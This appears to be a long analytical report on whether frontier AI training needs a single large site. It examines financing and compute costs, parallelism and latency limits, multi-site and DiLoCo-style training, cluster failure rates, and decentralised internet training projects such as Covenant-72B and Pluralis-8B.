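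The fixed commitments make this worse. Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity even if demand falls, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in December 2025 that it planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. That offers some protection, but the company has signed many of its largest contracts since then. Data center owners also rely on those contracts, because a tenant's promise to pay lets them finance new sites (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

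Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, though prices then partly recovered. That same week, on 19 November, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale in history. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares were trading about 14% above the offer price that afternoon. One successful sale doesn't prove that the money will last, but it would be unlikely if investors had already stopped funding AI companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had argued in August, also using Anthropic as an example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

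A crash would not necessarily meet the cost condition, which requires that the unbuilt cluster be clearly valuable. Investors might stop funding clusters because they no longer expected larger models to earn back their cost, and governments would have no reason to share a cluster that isn't worth building.

Governments could not easily step in to pay for even a valuable cluster. The Bank of England notes that public debt is rising relative to GDP around the world and that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates. A public facility would have to borrow in the same markets as the companies.

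### For whom the cost is too high

Today's largest training cluster does not meet the cost condition. Several companies have each paid for a site of similar size, and others rent enough capacity to train at the frontier. The United States could also afford one, as could other large economies if they made it a priority and could buy the chips.

Research institutions cannot afford even one run. CERN's annual budget, about $1.7 billion, would not cover the 100-day run in the example above, and most universities and smaller countries have far less to spend on a single scientific project. A medium-size rich country could pay for a run of a few billion dollars, but would find it much harder to justify a $35 billion site that loses most of its value within five years. Renting suits such a country better, provided that an owner will lease it enough chips at once and honor the lease when chips are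 scarce.

Larger clusters are harder to judge. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's price per unit, that capacity would cost about $80 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic raised in its record share sale. If the cost of the record site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass $200 billion in 2028. Epoch AI tracks no construction project of that size, and few companies could raise the money for one alone.

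A single owner rarely bears the whole cost of a frontier site. Bondholders lend part of the money, suppliers give credit, and tenants commit to years of rent before the building is finished. AI companies spread the cost through these contracts, much as CERN's members spread the cost of a collider by treaty. The arrangement works for as long as investors expect the models to make money.

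## Must all the chips for one training run be in one place?

Some of the chips in a training run have to be within a few metres of one another, but the whole run can cover a much wider area. Developers divide the work in several ways at once, and some of these require far more frequent exchanges of data between chips than others. Work that needs constant exchange has to stay inside a rack or a building, but if chips only need to exchange data every few seconds, they can, at least in theory, be in different states.

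### Four ways to divide the work

A frontier model is too big for a single chip. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes the training of a model with 535 billion weights. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips must store each weight in two formats, its gradient (the correction computed from the latest examples) and some running averages. That comes to 8.56 trillion bytes. One of Nvidia's B200 chips holds about 0.2 trillion, so storing the model during training takes at least 44 of them.

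Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) explains the main ways to split a run. They differ in how they divide the work of multiplying the data by large tables of weights in each layer of the network.

Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips. Each chip holds part of a table and computes part of the answer, and the chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications before they can go on. The data passes forward through the layers to produce an answer and backward to produce the gradients. In a model with 120 layers and two exchanges per layer in each direction, the chips therefore exchange results at least 480 times for each update of the weights. Because the chips wait during every exchange, developers use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which joins the 72 chips of a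 current rack.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip sends its output only to the next one, so there is less traffic. But the last chip is idle until the earlier ones have finished. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the data into small pieces and feeding them in one after another.

Expert parallelism is for models like DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token. The weights form groups called experts, which sit on different chips. In every layer that has experts, each token's data must travel to the chips with the right experts and back, so this method also requires chips to exchange data often.

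In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and its own examples, and the groups synchronise by averaging their gradients. Each gradient has one number for every weight in the model, which is a lot of data to send, but the groups exchange gradients only once per update. This makes data parallelism the natural choice for training across long distances.

Developers usually combine these methods. Falcon-180B, an older model, was trained on 4,096 chips split into 64 data-parallel groups, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips. In principle, each group could have been in a separate building.

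### How much work fits between two exchanges

The examples that the chips process between two updates are called a batch. Larger batches suit distant sites because they mean fewer updates and therefore fewer exchanges. But each batch only estimates the best direction in which to change the weights, much as an opinion poll estimates how people will vote. Once the sample is large enough, adding to it barely improves the estimate. Beyond this point, called the critical batch size, doubling the batch doubles the computation for each update without halving the number of updates the model needs.

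Nobody outside the leading companies knows the critical batch size for a frontier model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens. Published experiments suggest the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, so runs with more data can use larger batches.

Batch size also affects how far a run can grow at a single site. When more chips share a run of fixed length, each does a smaller piece of every multiplication, and small pieces are inefficient. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Once the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI estimated that three-month runs would start to lose efficiency at about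 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A harder limit, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, comes from latency, the time a signal takes to get from one chip to another. Suppose a model has N weights and L layers, and its developer trains it on 20N tokens, a common rule for making the best use of computing. With batches of B tokens, training takes 20N/B updates. Each update includes 4L exchanges in sequence, and each exchange takes at least a time t. All of this has to fit into the length of the run, T:

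(20N ÷ B) × 4Lt ≤ T

N ≤ TB ÷ (80Lt)

Epoch AI uses three months for T, 4 million tokens for B, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The largest possible model then has about 400 trillion weights. At six operations per weight per token, training it takes 120N² operations, or about 2 × 10³¹.

The same formula shows why tensor parallelism cannot extend between cities. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a distance of 1,000 km raises the latency from 9 microseconds to about 5,000. The largest possible model shrinks by a factor of more than 500, and the largest possible run shrinks by the square of that factor, to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an eighth of the size of Grok 4's run.

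Both limits could change, because they depend on how fast batches can grow. Using a more generous formula for batch size, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, Epoch AI found that training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The difference will matter soon, because Colossus 2 at its present size could perform roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the lower limit. If the largest sites keep growing at the recent rate, one will reach that limit in a little over a year, though chips and the links between them have improved since Epoch AI made the estimate.

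### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* contains the most detailed public design for spreading a frontier training run over long distances. The run would use 10,000 megawatts (MW), more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. Each plant would have a data centre nearby, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect the data centres in a ring.

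That much power could run about 51,000 Nvidia racks holding a total of 3.7 million chips. At 30% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's run. Epoch AI imagines using this computation to train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for any token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of data. The six-operations rule gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for that training, which is consistent with the estimate of what the chips could perform.

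The design would use only data parallelism between sites. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million updates. A hundred-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each batch.

After each batch, the sites have to add up their gradients. With 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion weights, every link in the ring carries about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits per second, which would take about 190 milliseconds to carry this data. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and Epoch AI rounds the total to 220 milliseconds. If all the chips stood idle during that time, the run would take less than 5% longer. In practice, they could do some work while the gradients travelled.

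A 6-petabit link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is cheap to build over land. Burying the fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre itself costs less than $7,000 per kilometre, which together come to $290 million for the whole ring. Switches add $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.2% of the combined cost of the buildings ($90 billion) and racks ($150 billion).

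Epoch AI's cost list leaves out the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, a 6-petabit link needs 7,500 channels. Each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the whole ring needs 345,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, which is more than eight times the listed cost of the network but under 2% of the cost of the buildings and racks.

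The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI's 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments, and about 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch. With smaller batches the sites would have to synchronise more often, and each exchange would still take 220 milliseconds. The table shows the delay to a 100-day run if the chips did nothing during the exchanges:

| Source of the batch size | Tokens per batch | Time per batch | Delay |
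|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 1.1 billion | 4.8 seconds | 5 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's batch, scaled up by the square-root rule | 730 million | 3.2 seconds | 7 days |
| The 2024 formula of Zhang and colleagues | 280 million | 1.2 seconds | 18 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's batch, unchanged | 63 million | 0.27 seconds | 81 days |

The last row is too pessimistic, since there is good evidence that batches can grow with the data. Tripling the bandwidth would cut the 18 days to about 7. So the design probably works, though it depends on large batches and would make training take several per cent longer. The design also exceeds Epoch AI's own earlier limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which assumed much smaller batches.

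Epoch AI assumes that each site can already coordinate its own chips, and it considers only pre-training, the hardest stage to split. A real developer would use much of its computing for reinforcement learning and for producing synthetic training data. In both, many groups of chips generate text separately, each with its own copy of the model, and need to exchange much less data than in pre-training.

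### Synchronising less often

The 23-site design uses ordinary training and pays for a very fast network. Researchers at Google DeepMind have taken the opposite approach, which is to change the training so that a slow network is enough. Their method is called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out how it works:

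1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with identical weights. Each gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each learner trains alone for a number of steps, updating its own copy of the weights as if it were the only one. The copies drift apart.
3. The learners compare their new weights with the shared weights they started from and average the differences.
4. A second, "outer" update applies the average difference to the old shared weights. Every learner continues from the result.

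Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and two learners move it to 0.520 and 0.510. The average change is +0.015, so simple averaging would give 0.515. DiLoCo instead treats the +0.015 as a suggested direction and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous outer updates. If the weight has been rising for several rounds, momentum moves it past 0.515. The researchers found that this produces much better models than simple averaging.

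If the learners exchange results every 24 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 24. But it would all arrive in one burst, which the network would have to be fast enough to handle. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them in turn to keep traffic steady. The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps later.

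These versions still made every learner wait for the slowest. Google DeepMind removed that requirement in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. It can proceed with a single learner, but waits briefly for others when that would not delay any learner. Learners that have processed more data count for more in the average. If a learner fails, the others continue, and when it returns it copies the current model weights from a healthy one.

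For a model with 5 billion weights trained across eight data centres, conventional data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84. Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculated both figures in a simulation in which each step takes one second. The lower figure also depends on compressing each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second, still only a sixtieth of the bandwidth that conventional data parallelism needs.

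Bandwidth needs grow in proportion to the number of weights, so these results also give a rough estimate of what Epoch AI's imaginary model would require. It has 14,400 times as many weights, and its steps take about five seconds. The simulated requirement for steps of that length is 0.17 gigabits per second. Multiplying by 14,400 gives about 2.4 terabits per second, which is less than a thousandth of the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design and about 1% of what MAREA can carry. Bandwidth alone therefore wouldn't prevent the sites from being on different continents.

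### Does the model turn out as well?

Reducing the bandwidth needed for training is useful only if the resulting model is no worse. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which announced the method, reports that real models trained this way scored an average of 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The difference is small enough to be chance.

The detailed results, from models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, are slightly more mixed. On text, Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.7 points behind conventional training at the smallest size and 0.2 points ahead at the largest. On images, it was behind at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. After light post-training, a model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored almost 3 points lower than the conventional one on a knowledge test and almost 12 points higher on a mathematics test, which suggests that single scores at this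 size are mostly noise.

The experiments are also very small next to frontier runs. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's run was some 17,000 times larger. The number of learners could matter too. A small model performed slightly worse with 16 learners than with 8, and a network like Epoch AI's would have at least 23. The researchers expect larger models and more data to close such gaps, and their text results suggest they will, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

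Google DeepMind tried the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because nobody running conventional training over that distance would choose such a slow network, and the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". In the same experiment, the distant learners trained at about the same speed as learners in a single data centre, which is better evidence for the method.

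### Large clusters fail often

Distance is not the only reason to loosen the links between chips. In conventional training one broken chip can stop the whole run, and the average time between failures falls as the number of chips rises:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this case and measured "goodput", the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners achieved 88%. Conventional training achieved 27% when it could not continue without the broken chips, and 58% when it could, as one of Google's existing systems can.

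Real chips may also be more reliable than the simulated ones. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse Wonder models in New Albany, Ohio. The runs had one interruption for about every 47,000 chip-hours, or more than five years per chip. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 chips in Google's simulation. The conventional system that can drop broken chips would then achieve goodput of between 80% and 88%, and eight decoupled learners about 97%. The gain from decoupling would still be valuable on a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars, but companies can manage without it for now. Meta reports goodput of more than 85% for pre-training.

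A company might therefore adopt looser synchronisation even if all its chips were on one campus. Moving some of the learners to another state would then be a much smaller step.

### What companies do now

Frontier training runs already use chips in more than one building. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings. Epoch suspects there were two to four, close together and perhaps on one campus. Meta's Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, connected by miles of fibre. Lee and colleagues say it will eventually have about a million chips working "in lockstep".

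Training over longer distances is at an earlier stage. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has the most advanced plans. It wants a network of large sites "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", as Epoch AI quotes the company (Azure is its cloud service). The Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is part of this plan, is about 1,000 km from Fairwater Atlanta. A signal between the two takes at least 5 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters if they exchange gradients every few seconds.

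Suppliers now sell equipment for connecting chips at different sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, which join data centres in different regions. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a commercial cluster with 83 km of fibre between its sites, a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. That round-trip time is plausible, since light takes 0.83 milliseconds to travel through the fibre and back. Gradients for a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take about a third of a second to cross such a link.

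No company appears to have published the speed, cost and quality of a frontier run split between distant cities. Developers disclose little about their training, so such runs may well have happened. The public record consists of frontier runs in neighbouring buildings, a test by Nvidia, and a model with 12 billion weights trained across the United States. Together with Epoch AI's design, this is good evidence that frontier training does not strictly need one place. It is weaker evidence that the penalty for splitting a run would be only a few per cent, and the place condition depends on the size of that penalty.

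### Why they still build large campuses

Companies still build sites of a gigawatt or more, even though the network is cheap, partly because a split run is harder to manage. Long-distance links can break, and engineers have to schedule work, save progress and track down faults across many sites. The company also has to find land, permits and skilled workers in many places instead of one, and get permission to lay fibre across state lines.

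A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus. If someone invented a better method that needed constant communication between all the chips, the owner of 23 scattered sites could not use it at full scale. Epoch AI notes that the current trend towards reinforcement learning and artificial data favours scattered sites, but a company that expects to use its buildings for decades may not want to rely on that trend continuing.

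The main argument for spreading the chips across several sites is power. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Electricity companies hesitate to build lines and power stations for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and even the largest American transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites can use capacity that already exists. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the existing American grid could support 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

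Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to split runs only when they have no better option. It thought single sites would grow to about a gigawatt, and companies would prefer several sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts. The two largest sites already exceed one gigawatt and a larger one is under construction, so companies are still finding places to put very large clusters.

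## Can independent owners train a frontier model together over the internet?

A company that trains across several states still has one set of engineers and can buy all the fibre it needs. When independent owners train a model together over the internet, any of them may leave at any moment, and their connections are thousands of times slower. Several groups have trained language models this way, the largest of which has 72 billion weights. Frontier runs use at least a thousand times as much computation. Finding enough chips to close that gap would probably be harder than connecting them.

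### Eight days for one synchronisation

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) imagines training DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion weights, over household connections that upload 60 megabits per second. In plain data parallelism, each participant sends 32 bits per weight twice, once to add up the gradients and once to pass on the result:

671 billion × 32 × 2 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

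That is about eight days. DeepSeek's run took roughly 235,000 updates, so over these connections it would last about 5,000 years.

With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, participants can train alone for as many as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to ten, which is still too long, so participants also have to send less data each time.

Owners can start by rounding the numbers they send each other. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in 2024, used 8 bits per number instead of 32, so each exchange took a quarter of the time.

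They can also send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

A participant who threw away the other 98% of the changes would lose many that are small but steady. Error feedback prevents this by having the participant keep a record of what it hasn't sent and add it, slightly reduced, to the next round's changes. Suppose a weight should rise by 0.010 every round, but only changes above 0.035 are sent. With the 5% reduction used for Covenant-72B, the accumulated change grows to 0.0195 in the second round, 0.0285 in the third and 0.037 in the fourth, when the participant sends it.

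With this compression and 30 steps between exchanges, transmission in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take about 15 months at 60 megabits per second, or less than a month at a gigabit per second.

### Splitting the model between owners

These methods shrink the messages, but few people can join because every participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent.

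Pluralis, a research laboratory, divides the model's layers between owners instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages. Participants could join with a single graphics card and a connection of 200 megabits per second.

Each stage has to pass 335 megabits to the next for a 4,096-token piece of text, because each token is represented by 5,120 numbers of 16 bits. Sending that much data takes 1.7 seconds at the minimum connection speed. The computing at each stage took only about 0.3 seconds, so the chips would have spent most of their time waiting. Pluralis therefore built the model so that the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly from about 50, which cuts the transfer to less than 0.02 seconds plus the delay of the connection. Slow connections are less of a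 problem for larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the computing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since most of the machines only generate attempts at problems and send back text. A smaller group of machines uses the scored attempts to update the model. The attempts can come from weights several versions old, so the machines generating them don't have to wait for the latest copy.

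Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights designed to compete with the reasoning models of the day (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*). More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that did the training. But the project started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect then post-trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

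### What the projects have trained

These are the main pre-training runs with published figures for size and data:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | anyone with eight B200s |
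| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | anyone with a suitable graphics card |

Before Pluralis-8B, the same laboratory tested its layer-splitting technique, Protocol Models, on a model with 8 billion weights, then trained one with 7.5 billion weights through a network of volunteers.

The early models were poor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 40B scored 24.2%. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, described the run as a test of the method. *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's subsequent move "from provability to performance".

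Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison slightly favors the internet method, because Covenant-72B was trained on newer data. After post-training, Covenant-72B scored well below a centrally trained model of similar size on school mathematics (64% to 79%), but above it on harder mathematics. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls the run "a long way from the frontier" because it used only about 160 chips at a time.

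Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. They also report that no participant uploaded at more than 110 megabits per second or downloaded at more than 500. At those speeds, 70 seconds is too short. Uploading one compressed update of about 16 gigabits would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 others would take ten minutes. The reported times make sense if the limits were in megabytes, but that would mean download speeds of 4 gigabits per second, far above an ordinary household connection.

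Pluralis-8B is a better test of ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and the network trained at 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster. Avraham and colleagues also trained the same model on a cluster for the first 27,000 of its 60,000 steps, and the cluster's version made slightly fewer errors. Both versions used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the harm from unreliable machines and missed exchanges.

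The run was tiny, however. Its chips had a combined peak speed of about 40 H100s, and at 63% efficiency they did the work of 25. Renting 25 H100s for 40 days at $2 per chip-hour costs $48,000.

Two projects have partly trained models with at least 100 billion weights, but neither finished. In 2026 the company Macrocosmos trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 rented chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the usual speed. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, having used about a 700th of the computation of Covenant-72B. Clark, in *Import AI 418*, describes an earlier Chinese test, DiLoCoX, which partly trained a model with 107 billion weights over a network artificially slowed to 1 gigabit per second. The model's error was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for conventional training. Neither project tested training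 on chips owned by strangers.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans for a far larger run on SN3, a part of Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B. Bittensor pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. The model SN3 produced that summer, Teutonic-I, has 8.6 billion weights. Its intended successor has 110 billion, but they were still random numbers when greyAll posted a copy in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

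Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B, although the developers do not name their training data or say whether it included test questions. It also avoids the problem of slow connections. As dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains, participants took turns downloading the best model so far, training it on their own machines and submitting the result, which replaced the old model if it was reliably better. Only 203 of 2,163 contests produced a new leader, so most challengers' work was discarded. Each participant also has to train the whole model alone, so the approach cannot work for a frontier model unless every participant has a large cluster.

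### A gap of a thousand and a head start

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. This is still true of Covenant-72B, which was finished in 2026. Since 2020, internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in:

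ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would fit a roughly 2,000-fold gap. Either way, training over the internet would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

There are already signs that the trend is slowing. Growth of 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, would lead to a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December, but none of the later projects described above comes close. A 100-day run using all of Colossus 2 would widen the gap to about 10,000-fold.

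Epoch AI does not think bandwidth will prevent training over the internet. It calculates that stronger compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times larger on eight times as much data, which takes 64 times the computation. Sending data during training would allow another fourfold increase in computation, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only 3% of the computation in Grok 4's run, but there are other techniques to try.

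The doubts it raises are about the supply of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, used people's spare computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a frontier model of the GPT-4 generation but only 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

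A training network might reach a larger scale if it paid people to take part, as Bitcoin does. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of Stargate Abilene. Bitcoin's machines cannot train a model, but $30 billion spent on AI chips would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says this would take three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three. The catch-up calculation requires far more growth. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, some 500 times what the Bitcoin-size network could do. Chips will improve by then, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

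Internet training also wastes more computation as more people join, because their copies of the model drift apart. In experiments with DiLoCo that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the computation, so the run needed 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss with n participants is:

1.5^(log₈ n)

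For 10,000 participants, log₈ n is about 4.4 and the efficiency loss is sixfold. Matching Grok 4 would then take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a network on the scale of Bitcoin could only train a model equal to one from 2025. This estimate extrapolates a long way from eight participants. Splitting the model's layers among participants might reduce the loss, since 10,000 participants who each hold a hundredth of the model would hold only 100 copies between them.

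### Who would supply the chips, and why?

The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the largest site had less than 2% of them. A modest share of idle time on the rest would be enough for a frontier run. But most of those chips belong to companies that can rent them out, so a shared run has to pay the owners or offer them a cause they want to support. Frontier developers have little reason to join because their own data centres are more efficient.

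The projects' developers think they can offer both. Prime Intellect wanted anyone to be able to contribute to open models, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Pluralis argues that the people who train a model together should own it together. Avraham and colleagues argue that if each participant holds only some of the layers, nobody can copy the model and leave, so the contributors can charge for its use and share the income. Open-weight projects such as Covenant-72B have no such income, because anyone can download the model.

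Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to help train Pluralis-8B, and 208 got in, usually after waiting for hours, because Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. Many were probably not home computers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory. Still, filling 60 places is weak evidence that people would lend the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier run needs.

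Cruz argues that training on older, scattered chips could become cheaper than using a data centre. One full copy of the Macrocosmos model ran on 16 older A100 chips for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B participant needed. Joining is also cheaper, at $1.25 an hour for a participant with one A100. But eight B200s have about 3.6 times the peak speed of 16 A100s for 2.5 times the price, so the newer chips are cheaper per operation. Macrocosmos hopes to save more by using chips that the owner can take back at short notice, which sometimes cost 90% less.

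Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor's payments. Software tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and rejected poor or copied work, and the organisers kept spare participants ready to replace any who left. An average of 24 participants were active at a time, but only 17 contributed to a typical update. The published settings imply that training took about 80 days, so at $50 an hour per active participant, the computing cost roughly $2.3 million. DeepSeek-V3's run took seven times as much computation and cost $5.6 million, so Covenant-72B was about three times as expensive per operation.

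A month after releasing Covenant-72B, its developers left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that they accused the network's founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it himself. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15* reports that they also said he had cut off the payments that were their income. If they are right, one person could decide whether the project continued, even though dozens of people owned the chips.

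Pluralis kept much of the control too. It ran the first and last stages of the model, which had 30% of the network's computing power, and some of the machines in every other stage. Its servers controlled who could join, assigned participants their layers and saved the model every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has all the weights, but in this run Pluralis could have assembled them. The project shows that a model can be trained on chips from many owners, but it still needed a central organiser.

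The owners could also be a few universities, companies or governments, each with its own cluster. They could lease fast lines and sign contracts that stop anyone from leaving partway through. With eight partners, the loss would be 1.5-fold by the older measurements and close to zero by Google DeepMind's newer ones. But to equal Colossus 2, each partner would have to contribute about 184,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $6 billion at that site's prices.

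## How much frontier research needs the whole cluster at once?

If the research worth doing needs a whole frontier cluster at once, the cluster is a single instrument, even if eight partners each paid for part of it. CERN's ring is a single instrument in this sense, because every collision uses all of it. AI developers publish almost nothing about how they divide a cluster's time between jobs, so the best evidence is what they spend.

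### Final runs are a minority of the bill

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) computing at three companies. OpenAI's total comes from press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose theirs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

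| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The accounts of the two Chinese companies do not list final runs separately, so Denain and Wu worked out the cost from the estimated FLOP of each released model:

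cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

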